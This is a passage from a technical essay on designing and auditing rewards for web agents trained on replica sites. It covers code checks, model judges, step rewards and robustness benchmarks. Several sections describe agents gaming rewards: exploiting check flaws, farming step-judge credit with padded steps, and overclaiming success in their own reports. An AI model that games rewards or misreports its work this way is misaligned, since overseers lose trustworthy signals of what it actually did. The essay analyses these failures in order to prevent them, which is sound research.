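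| Unsaved work | Fill in the form but don't submit it | Failure | The check reads the page instead of the stored booking |
| Unwanted change | Make the right booking but cancel the July one | Failure, if the developer protects existing bookings | The check looks only at new bookings |
| Alternative route | Open the listing from a saved list instead of a search | Success | The check requires a particular path |
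| Reset | Restore the site and make the right booking again | Success | The reset changes the records that the check relies on |

Near misses work best when each gets only one value wrong. The booking has six values to check: the user, the listing, the two dates, the guest count and the status. If the check ignores the guest count, a test with the wrong dates and the wrong guest count won't reveal this, because the check will reject the booking for its dates. The developer therefore needs at least six near misses, one for each value.

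The agent's real failures are a good source of more examples. In the best setting that Gan and colleagues tested, 13 of the 102 failures were answers given too early, eight were incomplete forms or edits, and six involved the wrong value or item. A check isn't ready for training if it catches an invented error but accepts an unsaved form.

These tests cover only the mistakes someone thought to include, so the developer should also review actual rollouts, taking one random sample from those the check accepted and another from those it rejected. Reviewing only rejected rollouts would reveal successes the check missed, but not failures it accepted. Reviewers should look at the stored data as well as the screenshots, preferably without seeing the check's verdict, which could influence theirs.

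Suppose the check accepts 200 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 800. Reviewers examine 100 from each group and find five false successes and four missed ones. Scaling up gives about 10 false successes among the 200 accepted and 32 missed successes among the 800 rejected. The estimates are:

t = 190 / (190 + 32) = 86%

f = 10 / (10 + 768) = 1.3%

The two groups had similar error rates, but the check rejected many more rollouts than it accepted, so it wrongly rejected about three times as many as it wrongly accepted. A developer who simply combined the two samples would misestimate the errors.

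The upper-limit formula also shows how many accepted rollouts to review. If reviewers find no false successes among 60, the share of false rewards could still be almost 5%. To lower the limit to 1%, they would need to review about 300 and find no false successes. The sample should cover many tasks, because 300 rollouts of one task would mostly test one check. It also has to be recent, because training changes the agent's behaviour and may lead it to states that no earlier rollout reached. A sudden rise in the reward for one task is a good reason to read some of its rollouts, because the agent may have either learned the task or found a fault in the check.

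After repairing a check, the developer should rerun all the earlier tests, because a change that stops the check from rejecting successes can also make it accept failures. For example, suppose the check rejects correct bookings because it expects "confirmed" and the site stores "Confirmed". Removing the status condition would fix this, but the check would then accept bookings that are still pending. Ignoring capitalization when comparing the status would fix the error and still reject pending bookings.

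## Combining checks with model judges

If the task is to book Harbour Loft and send the host a friendly message, code can check the booking and a model judge can assess the message. A reward that uses both is called a hybrid reward. Developers also add judges because a single verdict at the end of a long rollout gives the agent little to learn from.

Combining a programmatic check with a model judge can remove false successes if the judge can only withhold reward from work that passed the check, but it adds some if the judge can grant reward on its own.

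### Dividing tasks between code and a judge

The simplest hybrids score each rollout with either a code check or a model judge. In REAL, a collection of replica consumer sites from the startup AGI, code checks the stored data when the task is to change something, and a judge with a rubric scores the text when the task is to find information. The judge's mistakes can't affect a booking task, but the agent may learn to exploit them on information tasks. Developers should therefore track the rewards for the two types separately, because a rise in the average could come entirely from answers that the judge scores too highly.

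TimeWarp relies on a judge much less, using one as a fallback for the two goals that code doesn't score. These are fewer than 1% of the goals, so even a poor judge could have little effect on the average score.

It would be riskier to let a judge overturn the check's rejections. This could recover successes that the check missed, but in the WebArena-Lite audit, only about one in ten rejected rollouts was a real success. Given 100 rejected rollouts with 10 successes and 90 failures, a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures would reward 9 successes and 18 failures, so two-thirds of its rewards would be false. It would usually be better to have people review a sample of the rejected rollouts and repair the check.

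### Requiring both to pass

The opposite arrangement is to run the check first and let the judge rule only on rollouts that pass. Consider an invented set of 100 rollouts on the task of booking the room and messaging the host:

- 20 are fully correct.
- 30 make the right booking but send a bad message, which the check doesn't read.
- 50 get the booking wrong.

Suppose the check is always right about the booking, and the judge evaluates the whole rollout and accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of faulty work.

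| Reward given when | Correct rollouts rewarded | Faulty rollouts rewarded | Share of rewards that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The check passes | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| The judge accepts | 18 | 16 | 47% |
| Both | 18 | 6 | 25% |

The check alone does worst here because it ignores a requirement that many rollouts fail, even though it is always right about the booking. Requiring both removes all 50 wrong bookings, so the judge can wrongly accept only the 30 bad messages. It loses two real successes, which the judge wrongly rejects, and halves the number of judge calls from 100 to 50.

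The result depends on only a few of the numbers. Let s be the number of correct rollouts, n the number that pass the check but fail something else, t the share of correct rollouts that the judge accepts, and f the share of those n rollouts that it accepts. Then:

false share when both must pass = nf / (st + nf)

With s = 20, n = 30, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the false share is 6/24, or 25%. The formula doesn't include the judge's accuracy on wrong bookings because they never reach the judge. If the check covered more of the task, so that only 5 faulty rollouts passed it and 75 failed, the false share would fall to about 5%, while with the judge alone it would still be 47%.

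The most doubtful assumption is that the judge accepts 20% of every kind of failure. A rollout with a perfect booking and a poor message looks more like a success than one with no booking, and Wang, Gu and colleagues found that judges tend to accept partial work. Suppose the judge accepts half of the bad messages and only 2% of the wrong bookings. It still accepts 16 of the 80 failures, so the false share with the judge alone is still 47%. Requiring the check to pass as well lowers the false share only to 45%, because most of the failures the check removes are ones the judge would have rejected anyway.

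A developer can reduce this problem by showing the judge only the instruction and the message. If the judge then accepts only 5% of bad messages, the false share falls to about 8%.

Now suppose the check does make mistakes, and wrongly rejects a fifth of the correct bookings regardless of what the message says. The false share stays at 25%, because the check removes good and bad messages at the same rate, but only about 14 of the 20 real successes now earn reward. Using two strict tests in a row can therefore leave few examples to learn from.

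The mix of rollouts also changes during training. Under the check alone, a good message earns no more than a bad one, so the agent learns to make the booking but has no reason to improve its messages, and more of its failures become message failures. If all 80 failures were of this kind, the false share would be 80% with the check alone and 47% when both must pass, the same as with the judge alone. Requiring both does give the agent a reason to write better messages, since the judge passes 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. But as the agent masters what the code tests, the reward depends increasingly on the judge.

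### Partial credit

An agent also can't learn a task from a yes-or-no reward if the task is too hard for it to ever complete. Partial credit rewards the agent for the parts it did complete. Wang and colleagues allow for this in CUA-Gym by using code to test each part of the task separately, which gives denser feedback without a judge.

A partial-credit reward could give one-sixth of a point for each of the six values in the Harbour Loft booking. If two of eight rollouts book the room for the wrong number of guests and the other six book nothing, the two get 5/6 each and the six get 0. The mean is about 0.21, so training favours the two rollouts that made a booking. An all-or-nothing reward would give all eight rollouts 0.

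The same credit can be harmful once some rollouts succeed. In the table's group of eight rollouts, one is correct, six leave the guest count at its default, and one books nothing. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean.

| Result | Rollouts | Advantage, all or nothing | Advantage, one-sixth per value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct booking | 1 | +0.875 | +0.25 |
| Wrong guest count | 6 | −0.125 | +0.083 |
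| No booking | 1 | −0.125 | −0.75 |

With partial credit, training makes the six bookings with the wrong guest count more likely, and together they affect the agent more than the one correct booking does. CUA-Gym's training method also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

One remedy is to reserve much of the reward for fully correct bookings. If half of the point requires all six values to be right and the other half is partial credit, the six faulty bookings score 0.417 each. The group's mean is 0.4375, so the faulty bookings get a slightly negative advantage (−0.021), while the correct booking's advantage rises to +0.56. In a group with more empty rollouts, the faulty bookings could still get a positive advantage, which may be reasonable early in learning.

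Criteria that the starting state already satisfies also cause problems. "The July booking is unchanged" is true before the agent does anything, so if it counts towards the score, an idle agent earns points. A developer can instead make it a condition for receiving any credit.

Partial credit is much less suitable for choosing demonstrations to imitate, because a model trained to imitate a rollout also learns its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model on Claude Sonnet 4.6's rollouts, they kept only those with a full score of 1.

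### A final check and a judge of every step

For reinforcement learning in Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues combine a check of the final result with a judge that scores each step. They argue that the database is enough to determine whether a rollout succeeded but contains little information about the steps in between, because most intermediate states are neither right nor wrong. For example, searching for a room and opening its page may leave the stored data unchanged. With only the final check, a fifty-step rollout would get a single yes or no.

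The step judge, GPT-4.1, receives the screenshot from before the action, with the click target marked. It scores a step as 1 if the action clearly took effect, meaning the page's state or address changed and the next step builds on it. It scores a step as 0 for repeated actions, errors, loops, aimless scrolling, clicks that do nothing, and declaring the task finished too early. It is instructed to compare consecutive screenshots and ignore the agent's own account, which Pandya and colleagues describe as the most common source of undeserved credit.

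These criteria measure whether an action had an effect, not whether it was right. If the agent sets the guest count to two when the user asked for four, the page changes and the agent goes on to the next field, so the step would meet the criteria for a score of 1.

Training treats each step as a separate example, or row. The reward for a row is:

R_row = R_traj + λR_step

R_traj is the reward for the final result, and every step in the rollout receives it. R_step is the judge's 0 or 1 for that step, and λ is the weight given to the judge, which is 1 in this run. The advantage is the row's reward minus the mean over all rows from all rollouts of the same task:

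A_row = R_row − mean(R_group)

Suppose the task is to cancel the July booking, and two rollouts take three steps each. For simplicity, let pressing "Cancel" end the rollout.

| Rollout and step | R_traj | R_step | R_row | A_row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1: opens the list of bookings | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| A2: clicks a blank area | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A3: cancels the July booking | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
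| B1: opens the list of bookings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2: clicks a blank area | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B3: declares the task finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The six row rewards add up to 6, so their mean is 1. The useful first step of the failed rollout (B1) has the same advantage as the pointless click in the successful one (A2).

With the final check alone, every step in rollout A would get +0.5 and every step in rollout B −0.5. Training would encourage the pointless click in A and discourage the sensible first step in B. The step judge removes both mistakes when its scores are right.

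B1 and A2 tie because λ is 1. A useful step in a failed rollout earns λ, and an idle step in a successful rollout earns 1. With λ = 0.5, their advantages would be −0.25 and +0.25, so the final result would always count for more than the judge's opinion of a step. A developer who trusts the check more than the judge has a reason to set λ below 1. Pandya and colleagues report only the run with λ = 1.

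### Keeping the agent from collecting step rewards

An agent could try to earn step rewards without doing the task. Pandya and colleagues use three safeguards against this:

- **No step reward for a wrong ending.** If the final result is wrong, the last step gets a step reward of 0 whatever the judge thought. In the example, if the judge had mistakenly given B3 a 1, its advantage would have been about −0.17. The safeguard keeps it at −1.
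- **A penalty for stopping with the wrong result.** The agent loses a further 0.1, which the table leaves out. This is small compared with the 1 point available for a step.
- **No step rewards in validation.** The held-out tasks use only the final check. This doesn't prevent farming, but it can reveal it, since the training reward would rise without a matching rise in the validation score.

The first two safeguards apply when the agent stops, and they prevent it from gaining by guessing when to stop. They don't remove the rewards for earlier steps, so up to 49 steps in a failed 50-step rollout could still have a step reward of 1.

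How much harm this does depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose rollout B had taken thirty steps and the judge had approved the first 29. With the three steps of the successful rollout A included, the mean would be about 1.03, so each approved step in B would have a slightly negative advantage and the padding would not be rewarded.

A group in which every rollout fails has no such protection. Suppose two rollouts both fail to cancel the booking, and the judge scores their steps 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, so the three approved steps get +0.5 and the other three get −0.5. This group would have no effect on training under the final check alone, so the whole update comes from the judge. If the first rollout's extra approved step only opened an irrelevant menu, the agent learns to open that menu. Longer rollouts also contribute more rows, so a long failed rollout full of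 approved steps has more influence than a short one.

Task selection makes groups without a success less common. Pandya and colleagues had the starting model try each candidate task four times and kept only those it solved one to three times. Even so, if the agent solves a task a quarter of the time, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 10% of the time. A developer could skip these groups to prevent the judge from influencing their updates, but would lose the step feedback on tasks where the final check provides no training signal.

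Running the judge also takes a lot of compute. Each update uses 128 rollouts of up to 50 steps, so the judge may have to produce up to 6,400 step verdicts in addition to 128 final ones.

### What the Echoverse run achieved

The run covered five apps, for banking, software projects, forums, lodging and music. Of its 353 training tasks, 189 were rated hard and 288 required a change to stored data. Over 50 updates, the score on 125 held-out tasks (25 per app) rose from 58.8% to 68.0%.

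These tasks didn't appear in training, but they come from the same five synthetic apps, so the score shows improvement on new tasks in familiar software. The agent couldn't have raised the score just by getting high ratings from the step judge, because only the final check counts toward it.

The gain is 11 or 12 tasks out of 125. The starting score of 58.8% equals 73.5 tasks, so it may be an average of several evaluations, though the paper doesn't explain the fraction. If the two scores came from separate samples of 125 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +21 points. Using the same tasks both times should narrow this interval, but the paper doesn't report how many tasks the agent gained and how many it lost. In the main evaluation, which used other samples of tasks, the starting model averaged about 63.5% on the same five apps, so the choice of tasks can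 move a score by several points.

The step judge's contribution is also unknown, because Pandya and colleagues didn't report a run with only the final check or only the judge. Their result shows that an agent can improve under a hybrid reward, but the final check alone might have done as well.

### CLIFT: more detail from the same judge

*CLIFT* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, compares a sparse reward with a denser one. Both parts of its system's reward come from language models. The reward formula has no programmatic check, though the word "certifies", used for part of the reward, can suggest one.

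The first part is a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which compares eight rollouts of the same task and scores each rollout and each step. The second is a bank of yes-or-no questions about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it took its answer from a page that contains the information. The agent's base model, which has not been trained on these tasks, answers the questions.

The system uses a question only if its answers agree with the judge. A question needs at least 50 observations and a running error measure below 0.10. The judge's average score must also differ by more than 0.02 between rollouts with a "yes" and rollouts with a "no". Few questions pass: in the main experiment, 44 of 992 ended up with any weight. The reward for a step is then:

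step reward = judge's step score + 0.15 × max(0, V)

V is the sum of the weights of the certified questions answered "yes" for the current page, and it ranges from −1 to +1. Positive weights indicate progress and negative weights indicate failure. If the judge gives a step 0.6 and V is +0.5, the reward is 0.675. If V is −0.5, the reward stays at 0.6, because the formula ignores negative totals. Zhang, Dai and colleagues chose this rule so that the questions could never lower the reward. As a result, the questions can't correct a judge's score that is too high, even when the answers indicate a false success.

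Certification is similarly limited because it shows only that a question predicts the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. If the judge consistently approves of forms that the agent filled in but never submitted, a question that favours such forms can pass. Zhang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the judge and that calibration may not expose a systematic bias.

They trained Gemma 4, a 31B model, for tasks in WebArena-Infinity, a collection of generated apps modelled on products such as Gmail and PayPal. The apps' own programs scored the finished agents on nine of these apps:

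| Version | Success rate | Average steps in successful rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 15.4 |
| One judge score per rollout | 64.7% | 18.5 |
| CLIFT's step rewards | 72.6% | 16.0 |
| CLIFT, choosing among several attempts at test time | 74.6% | 15.5 |

The rise from 64.7% to 72.6% is good evidence that more detailed feedback from a judge can help, particularly since programs rather than the judge measured it. In the last row, the agent attempts each task more than once and uses the questions to choose which attempt to submit, so that row isn't a result of training.

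The comparison doesn't show which part of CLIFT helped. The 72.6% version adds the judge's step scores and the certified questions, and it also calculates the advantage differently, by comparing steps at the same position and on the same page. The step scores might account for the whole gain. A run with those scores and the new grouping, but without the questions, would show whether the questions add to it.

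Zhang, Dai and colleagues suggest replacing the questions with short programs that test the state of the browser. The reward would then be based partly on evidence that doesn't depend on the model judge.

### Denser feedback from stored data

Code can supply step rewards in place of a judge. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks each task into conditions that code can test along the way. When the task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, the code checks that the agent has visited the product, the price is low enough, the right item is in the cart, the checkout form is valid, and the order has been placed.

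Let Ψ be the weighted share of these conditions that currently hold. The reward for a step is:

r = success + 0.5 × (Ψ after − Ψ before) − 0.2 × rejected − 0.01

"Success" is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise. "Rejected" is 1 if the step triggers a data change that breaks the site's rules. The final 0.01 is a penalty for every step.

If the five conditions count equally, putting the right mouse in the cart raises Ψ by 0.2 and earns 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09. Taking it out loses 0.11 and putting it back earns 0.09, a net loss of 0.02, so the agent can't farm the reward by repeating the same progress. Echoverse's formula has no built-in protection against this and relies on its step judge to recognise a loop and score it 0.

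The formula also rewards completing the task more than making partial progress. Before step costs, an agent that starts with no conditions met, satisfies four and stops earns at most 0.4, while one that places the order earns 1.5.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on their generated sites. They compared this reward with one based only on the final result, and tested the agents on three outside benchmarks: a subset of WebArena, the simulated shop WebShop, and the short browser tasks in MiniWoB++.

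| Test | Final result only | With progress rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out generated sites | 42.6% | 58.7% |
| WebArena subset | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 48.5% | 55.4% |

The figures are averages over three training runs. The reported uncertainty ranges overlap for the WebArena subset but not for WebShop or MiniWoB++. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the three papers that denser feedback helps, because both rewards were used on the same sites. Larger agents may gain less, since a model this small starts with little knowledge of websites and probably has more to learn from being told that it reached the right page.

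They also tested how well three measures of progress predict success in rollouts from partly trained agents: visible activity such as clicks, a language model's estimate from the pages, and the stored conditions. The stored conditions predicted success best. The language model overestimated progress when a page looked plausible but hidden database fields were wrong. They did not train agents on the language model's scores in this comparison, so it shows only that an agent could exploit this weakness.

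Progress conditions have their own drawbacks. Someone has to write them for every task, and they can favour one route. If a condition requires the agent to visit the product's page, an agent that adds the mouse straight from the search results gets no credit for that condition, although it can still earn the reward for success. The conditions also depend on the site being reliable. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that progress rewards helped less on generated sites that nobody had verified, where the pages and the stored data sometimes didn't match.

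How much a program can check between an agent's first step and its last depends partly on what the developer records. Pandya and colleagues point out that the database is of little use for these intermediate steps, since the stored data may not change while the agent searches for a room. But a replica's owner can also record which pages the agent has opened and what it has typed into a form. A model judge is more useful for steps that no simple condition describes, such as recovering sensibly from an unexpected error.

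### How much power to give the judge

Combining a programmatic check with a model judge reduces false successes when the reward requires both to approve and the judge can recognise failures that the check misses. The invented example shows how large the reduction can be, but its size depends on how often the judge wrongly approves those failures. The developer has to measure that error rate on those failures specifically, because a judge can be accurate overall and still approve many of them.

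Adding a model judge's step scores to a final check gives the agent denser feedback but doesn't change the verdict on the whole rollout. If the check accepts a booking for the wrong number of guests, the rollout still counts as a success, no matter how carefully the judge scores the steps. Partial credit and progress conditions also add feedback without changing the verdict, but the feedback comes from code instead of a judge.

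The judge's errors affect the reward again when the agent can earn reward from the judge's score without passing the check. The table shows where this can happen in each design.

| Design | Where the judge can reward faulty work |
| --- | --- |
| Code for changes, a judge for answers | On tasks that ask for an answer |
| Judge as a fallback | On tasks that code can't check |
| Judge as an appeal | On any rollout that the check rejects |
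| Check first, then judge | Only where the fault lies outside the check |
| Partial credit or progress conditions in code | Nowhere, since there is no judge |
| Final check plus a step judge (Echoverse) | On individual steps, and most of all when every rollout in a group fails |
| Judge's step scores plus certified questions (CLIFT) | On any step or rollout |

None of the three training experiments compares a check alone, a judge alone and the two together. A developer with a working replica could run that comparison by training three copies of the same agent on the same tasks, with the same number of rollouts. A fourth copy could be trained with progress conditions in place of the judge. The final check should score all four on held-out tasks. People should also review a sample of each agent's accepted rollouts against the stored data, because an agent trained on the check may have learned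 to exploit its flaws, and the check would not detect this.

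## What a replica leaves out

An agent can earn all its rewards on a replica by completing the tasks as intended and still be unprepared for the live web, because the replica lacks some features of real sites. Some are missing because they take time or money to build, such as the error message for a declined card. Developers leave out others on purpose. Pandya and colleagues, for example, accept a little less realism in exchange for Echoverse's fixed calendar and data.

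Developers can add a missing error message to a replica with more work. A calendar that advances with the real date is harder to include, because a fixed success check would no longer match the site.

| What is missing | Examples | Habit the agent may pick up or fail to learn | Usual reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface | Other layouts and controls, adverts, pop-ups | Looks for the search box where it always was; trusts every button | Cheap construction |
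| Behaviour | Permissions, errors, steps that depend on earlier ones | Assumes each click worked; repeats clicks that do nothing | Cheap construction |
| Data | Large volumes, messy entries, several possible matches | Opens the first result without comparing | Cheap construction, and partly control |
| Time | Redesigns, changing stock and dates, delays | Never rechecks a price; acts before the page has loaded | Control |
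| Other people | Replies, competing bookings | Treats sending a message as the end of the job | Control |
| Access barriers | Bot detection, login codes | Has no sensible response when a site stops it | Control |

These habits are what one would expect from training on a site that never penalises them. Researchers have tested only some of them.

### When the design changes

Ishmam and Marino built their TimeWarp sites in six designs to measure how a redesign affects an agent. The tasks and data stay the same across versions, while the layout, the page code and some of the steps change. In the oldest versions, the search box may be at the bottom of the page, and long articles have no table of contents. Version 5 imitates today's web, with icons in place of some labelled buttons and pop-up adverts in the shop. Version 6 is mostly a plain, minimal design.

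Agents that read the page's HTML coped better than agents that worked from screenshots. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, scored between 20.4% and 27.8% across the six versions when it read the HTML. When it used screenshots with numbered labels on the elements, it scored between 2.6% and 21.4%. People scored 97.1% on every version.

Ishmam and Marino then trained a text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on some versions and tested it on all six:

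| Trained on | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (today's web) | 6 (minimal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No version | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 raised the agent's score on that version by one point but roughly halved its score on version 5. A developer who tested the agent only on version 1 would have seen a slight improvement and missed the drop. Training on five versions raised the score on the sixth, which the agent had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Each version has 103 test goals, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the drop on version 5 is much larger.

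The five-version agent also had about five times as many demonstrations. Ishmam and Marino found that scores under this training method rose steadily with the number of demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra demonstrations rather than the extra designs. A fairer comparison would give the single-version agent the same number of demonstrations, drawn from additional tasks.

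Training on more designs didn't help when the model learned to copy only the teacher's actions. It averaged 19.5% after training on version 6 alone and 18.5% after training on all six versions, both slightly below its untrained score of 20.4%. It reached 37.7% when it also learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes. A plan such as "find the article, then compare the two dates" still applies after a redesign, but a click on a particular element often doesn't.

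Much smaller changes, to an app's appearance or text, can also affect how often an agent succeeds. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave seven agents fifteen short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in six simple apps, and varied the colours, the font or the text while keeping the tasks the same. UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots, did worse when the apps had a dark theme, and it got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often. For three of the agents, success varied more than twice as much across versions of the apps as across repeated runs on one version. The agents are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes, but a score from a single fixed replica can't show whether they are.

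### When the site misbehaves

Pandya and colleagues attribute some of agents' bad habits to shallow replicas, which don't fully support the workflows an agent has to learn. If each task is short and self-contained, an early mistake causes no problems later, and the agent may learn to loop or to repeat clicks that have no effect. On a live site, nobody can repair the page mid-task, so the agent has to notice that nothing happened and try something else.

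*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents handle disturbances on websites. It tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated sites, first with the sites clean and then with one kind of disturbance at a time. The score is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, so unfinished tasks can earn partial credit.

| Disturbance | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 53.9% |
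| Decoy and redundant elements in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Controls and text resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% |
| Actions fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.1% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Some single clicks become double clicks, with a notice on the page | 31.3% |
| The same change without a notice | 26.2% |

The paper reports a clean average of 54.3%, but the eight scores it lists average 53.9%. People passed every checkpoint in every setting and needed only a few extra steps.

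The double-click rule hurt performance most, but it is also the least realistic disturbance, since few websites work that way. Still, it showed that when a click did nothing, many agents repeated it until they ran out of steps. A written notice recovered only about five points. The models also became worse at judging their own work. In the worst case, an agent claimed 5.3 successes for each real one, so a model judge that relies on the agent's account would be least reliable on the most disruptive sites.

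Ordinary network trouble is a more realistic test. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, placed a proxy between the agent's browser and existing test sites. The proxy can delay a response or replace it with an error page, and the site itself stays as it was. They ran agents based on GPT-4o on WebArena's self-hosted applications and on REAL's copies of consumer sites:

| Condition | WebArena | REAL |
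| --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Network error, agent told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Server error, agent told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% |

A person would reload the page after a network error, but these agents often gave up. On WebArena, network errors cut the average number of steps from 12.6 to 3.2 because the agent reported the task as impossible. Telling the agent to refresh recovered between a third and a half of the loss there. The instruction made little difference on REAL, where the apparent decline after network errors is one task out of 112. Because some WebArena tasks really are impossible, the 3.7% may include agents that gave up and happened to be right.

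GPT-4o is an old model, and it started from low scores. The software that operates the browser may also cause some of the trouble with slow pages. Kara and colleagues found that agents using the Playwright controller did notably worse when scripts arrived more than five seconds late, while an agent using the Selenium controller handled delays of up to about thirty seconds. A developer should rule out the controller as the cause before training an agent to handle slow pages.

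Kara and colleagues added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. The GPT-4o agent clicked its "accept" button in 109 of 112 tasks. Some agents then continued the original task on the unrelated site, and one typed "laptop" into its search box. An agent gets no practice at ignoring irrelevant buttons if it trains on a replica that has none.

Newer models have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of disturbance to locally hosted web pages and Android apps and tested seven agents, six of them running on GPT-5.5. The best web agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. In relative terms, delays and interruptions reduced success by 35.3%, misleading or contradictory content by 26.7%, controls that respond oddly by 23.1%, and visual clutter by 16.0%.

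The ranking depends partly on how Wu and colleagues ran the test. Each attempt was limited to ten actions, so a delay that takes two or three uses up a large part of the limit. The figure for delays and interruptions also includes incoming calls and notifications on phones, and no attempt succeeded on the tasks these affected. A GPT-5.5 judge scored the attempts, though it agreed with people on 94% of a sample.

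Visual clutter hurt agents less here than a redesign did in TimeWarp, perhaps because a redesign can change the steps in a task as well as the site's appearance. Money may therefore be better spent on simulating slow pages and failed requests than on making a replica look exactly like the original.

### Thin and tidy data

In a small database, the first search result is often the right one, and an agent can learn to open it without reading the others. TimeWarp's sites make this shortcut less reliable. The shop has about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, in multiple variants. The encyclopedia's search is sensitive to wording, and the news site's search returns many loosely related articles, so an agent usually has to go back and search again.

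The apps that most need a replica tend to have the least data. Echoverse's forum, which uses real comments, has about four million rows in its database. The generated banking app has about 1,800 rows, the health records app has about 2,800, and the calendar has 196 events.

Generated data is also tidy, because the rules that keep it consistent prevent the contradictions and half-finished entries that build up in a real office. This is partly deliberate, since messy data makes the correct answer unclear. If a user asks to message Anna and knows three people called Anna, the agent should probably ask which one. A check that expects a message to one particular Anna would fail the agent for asking and pass it for guessing correctly.

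The amount of text on a page also matters. Ullrich and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to the task in 3% of runs with the default content, and in 40% to 45% with long or deliberately misleading descriptions. Kimi-VL succeeded in 63% of runs on its best version of the apps and 4% on its worst, and did worst with German text and misleading descriptions. The effects differed between models, so a developer can't assume that content that causes errors in one agent will cause them in another.

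### Time, other people and access barriers

On a site with fixed data, the price in the search results is always the price at checkout. An agent that never checks the total before paying will do as well as one that does, so training doesn't reward checking. The agent also never sees a familiar site redesigned.

Site changes are harmful during training, however. Amazon AGI Lab points out that an overnight redesign can make a previously correct demonstration misleading. Retraining on the latest design can also make agents worse at earlier ones. When Ishmam and Marino trained agents on version 6 of their sites and then on version 1, the agents' scores on version 6 fell. Developers who add new designs should keep training on some of the old ones.

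A replica also leaves out the actions of other people. EchoStay, the lodging site in Echoverse, has about 6,100 users and 5,400 bookings in its database. But each rollout gets its own copy of that database, so no other guest can take the room while the agent is comparing prices. Messages reach the host's inbox, but nobody replies. The agent therefore gets no practice at waiting for a reply, reading it and changing its plan, although much office work consists of this.

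Developers leave out bot detection because it would stop their own training runs. It is also less clear what they would want the agent to learn from it. If a site asks for a login code, the agent should ask the user for it, and a replica could easily include such a page and check that the agent asks. But rewarding the agent for passing a test meant to keep bots out would train it to defeat the site's defences. Handing control back to the user is a safer goal. Kara and colleagues note that WebVoyager's developers programmed the agent to go to Google whenever it meets such a test or an error. This doesn't help a user who needs that particular site.

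There is much less evidence about people and access barriers than about design and faults. For example, Kara and colleagues' proxy can imitate the response a site sends when a client makes too many requests, but their experiments used a general server error instead. Blocking also lowers an agent's score on live sites regardless of what the agent has learned, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from a lack of practice.

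### Putting variety back

Developers can restore some variety without giving up control by keeping each site fixed but building many of them. Pandya and colleagues did this for date pickers and search filters, which their agent often failed to operate. Their 100 training sites for date pickers use six kinds of picker in ten settings. Another 80 sites, used only for testing, have ten kinds that the agent never saw in training, including scroll wheels, calendars shaded like heat maps and pickers for fiscal quarters. Some tasks also require the agent to work out the date, such as the last Thursday of January 2026. For search filters, they built 200 training sites with twenty kinds of control and 100 test sites with nine unfamiliar kinds of filter panel.

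They trained separate copies of a 9B model on the date sites, the filter sites and both:

| Test on unfamiliar controls | Before training | Date sites only | Filter sites only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date pickers | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Filters | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a rule rather than a layout, and that the two skills reinforce each other. But the middle columns show that training on filters alone produced 16.7 of the 23.3 points gained on date pickers, and training on dates alone produced 19.3 of the 22.0 points gained on filters. So much of the improvement may come from something more general, such as learning to fill in and submit a form on small generated sites. Training a copy of the model on the same number of small sites with neither control would help settle this. The much larger GPT-5.4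 scored 94.7% on the unfamiliar date pickers, so the agent still had considerable room to improve.

Developers can add faults back in a similar way. WAREX's proxy doesn't change the site's database, so a check on stored data still works. Random faults would make the rewards in group-relative training depend partly on luck. The proxy can instead trigger a fault at a specific event, such as the second time the agent opens the checkout page, so that every attempt that gets there meets the same error.

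Suppose the agent submits a booking and the proxy replaces the confirmation with an error page. The server may already have saved the booking, in which case retrying would book the room twice. A careful agent would look at the list of bookings before retrying, and a check that allows exactly one new booking would reward it for doing so.

A replica could also script changes in stock and bookings by other guests. For example, another guest might take the last room when the agent opens the payment page. Depending on the instruction, the check would then accept either booking the next cheapest room or asking the user what to do. Each task can also have its own fixed date, so the date varies between tasks without changing during a task.

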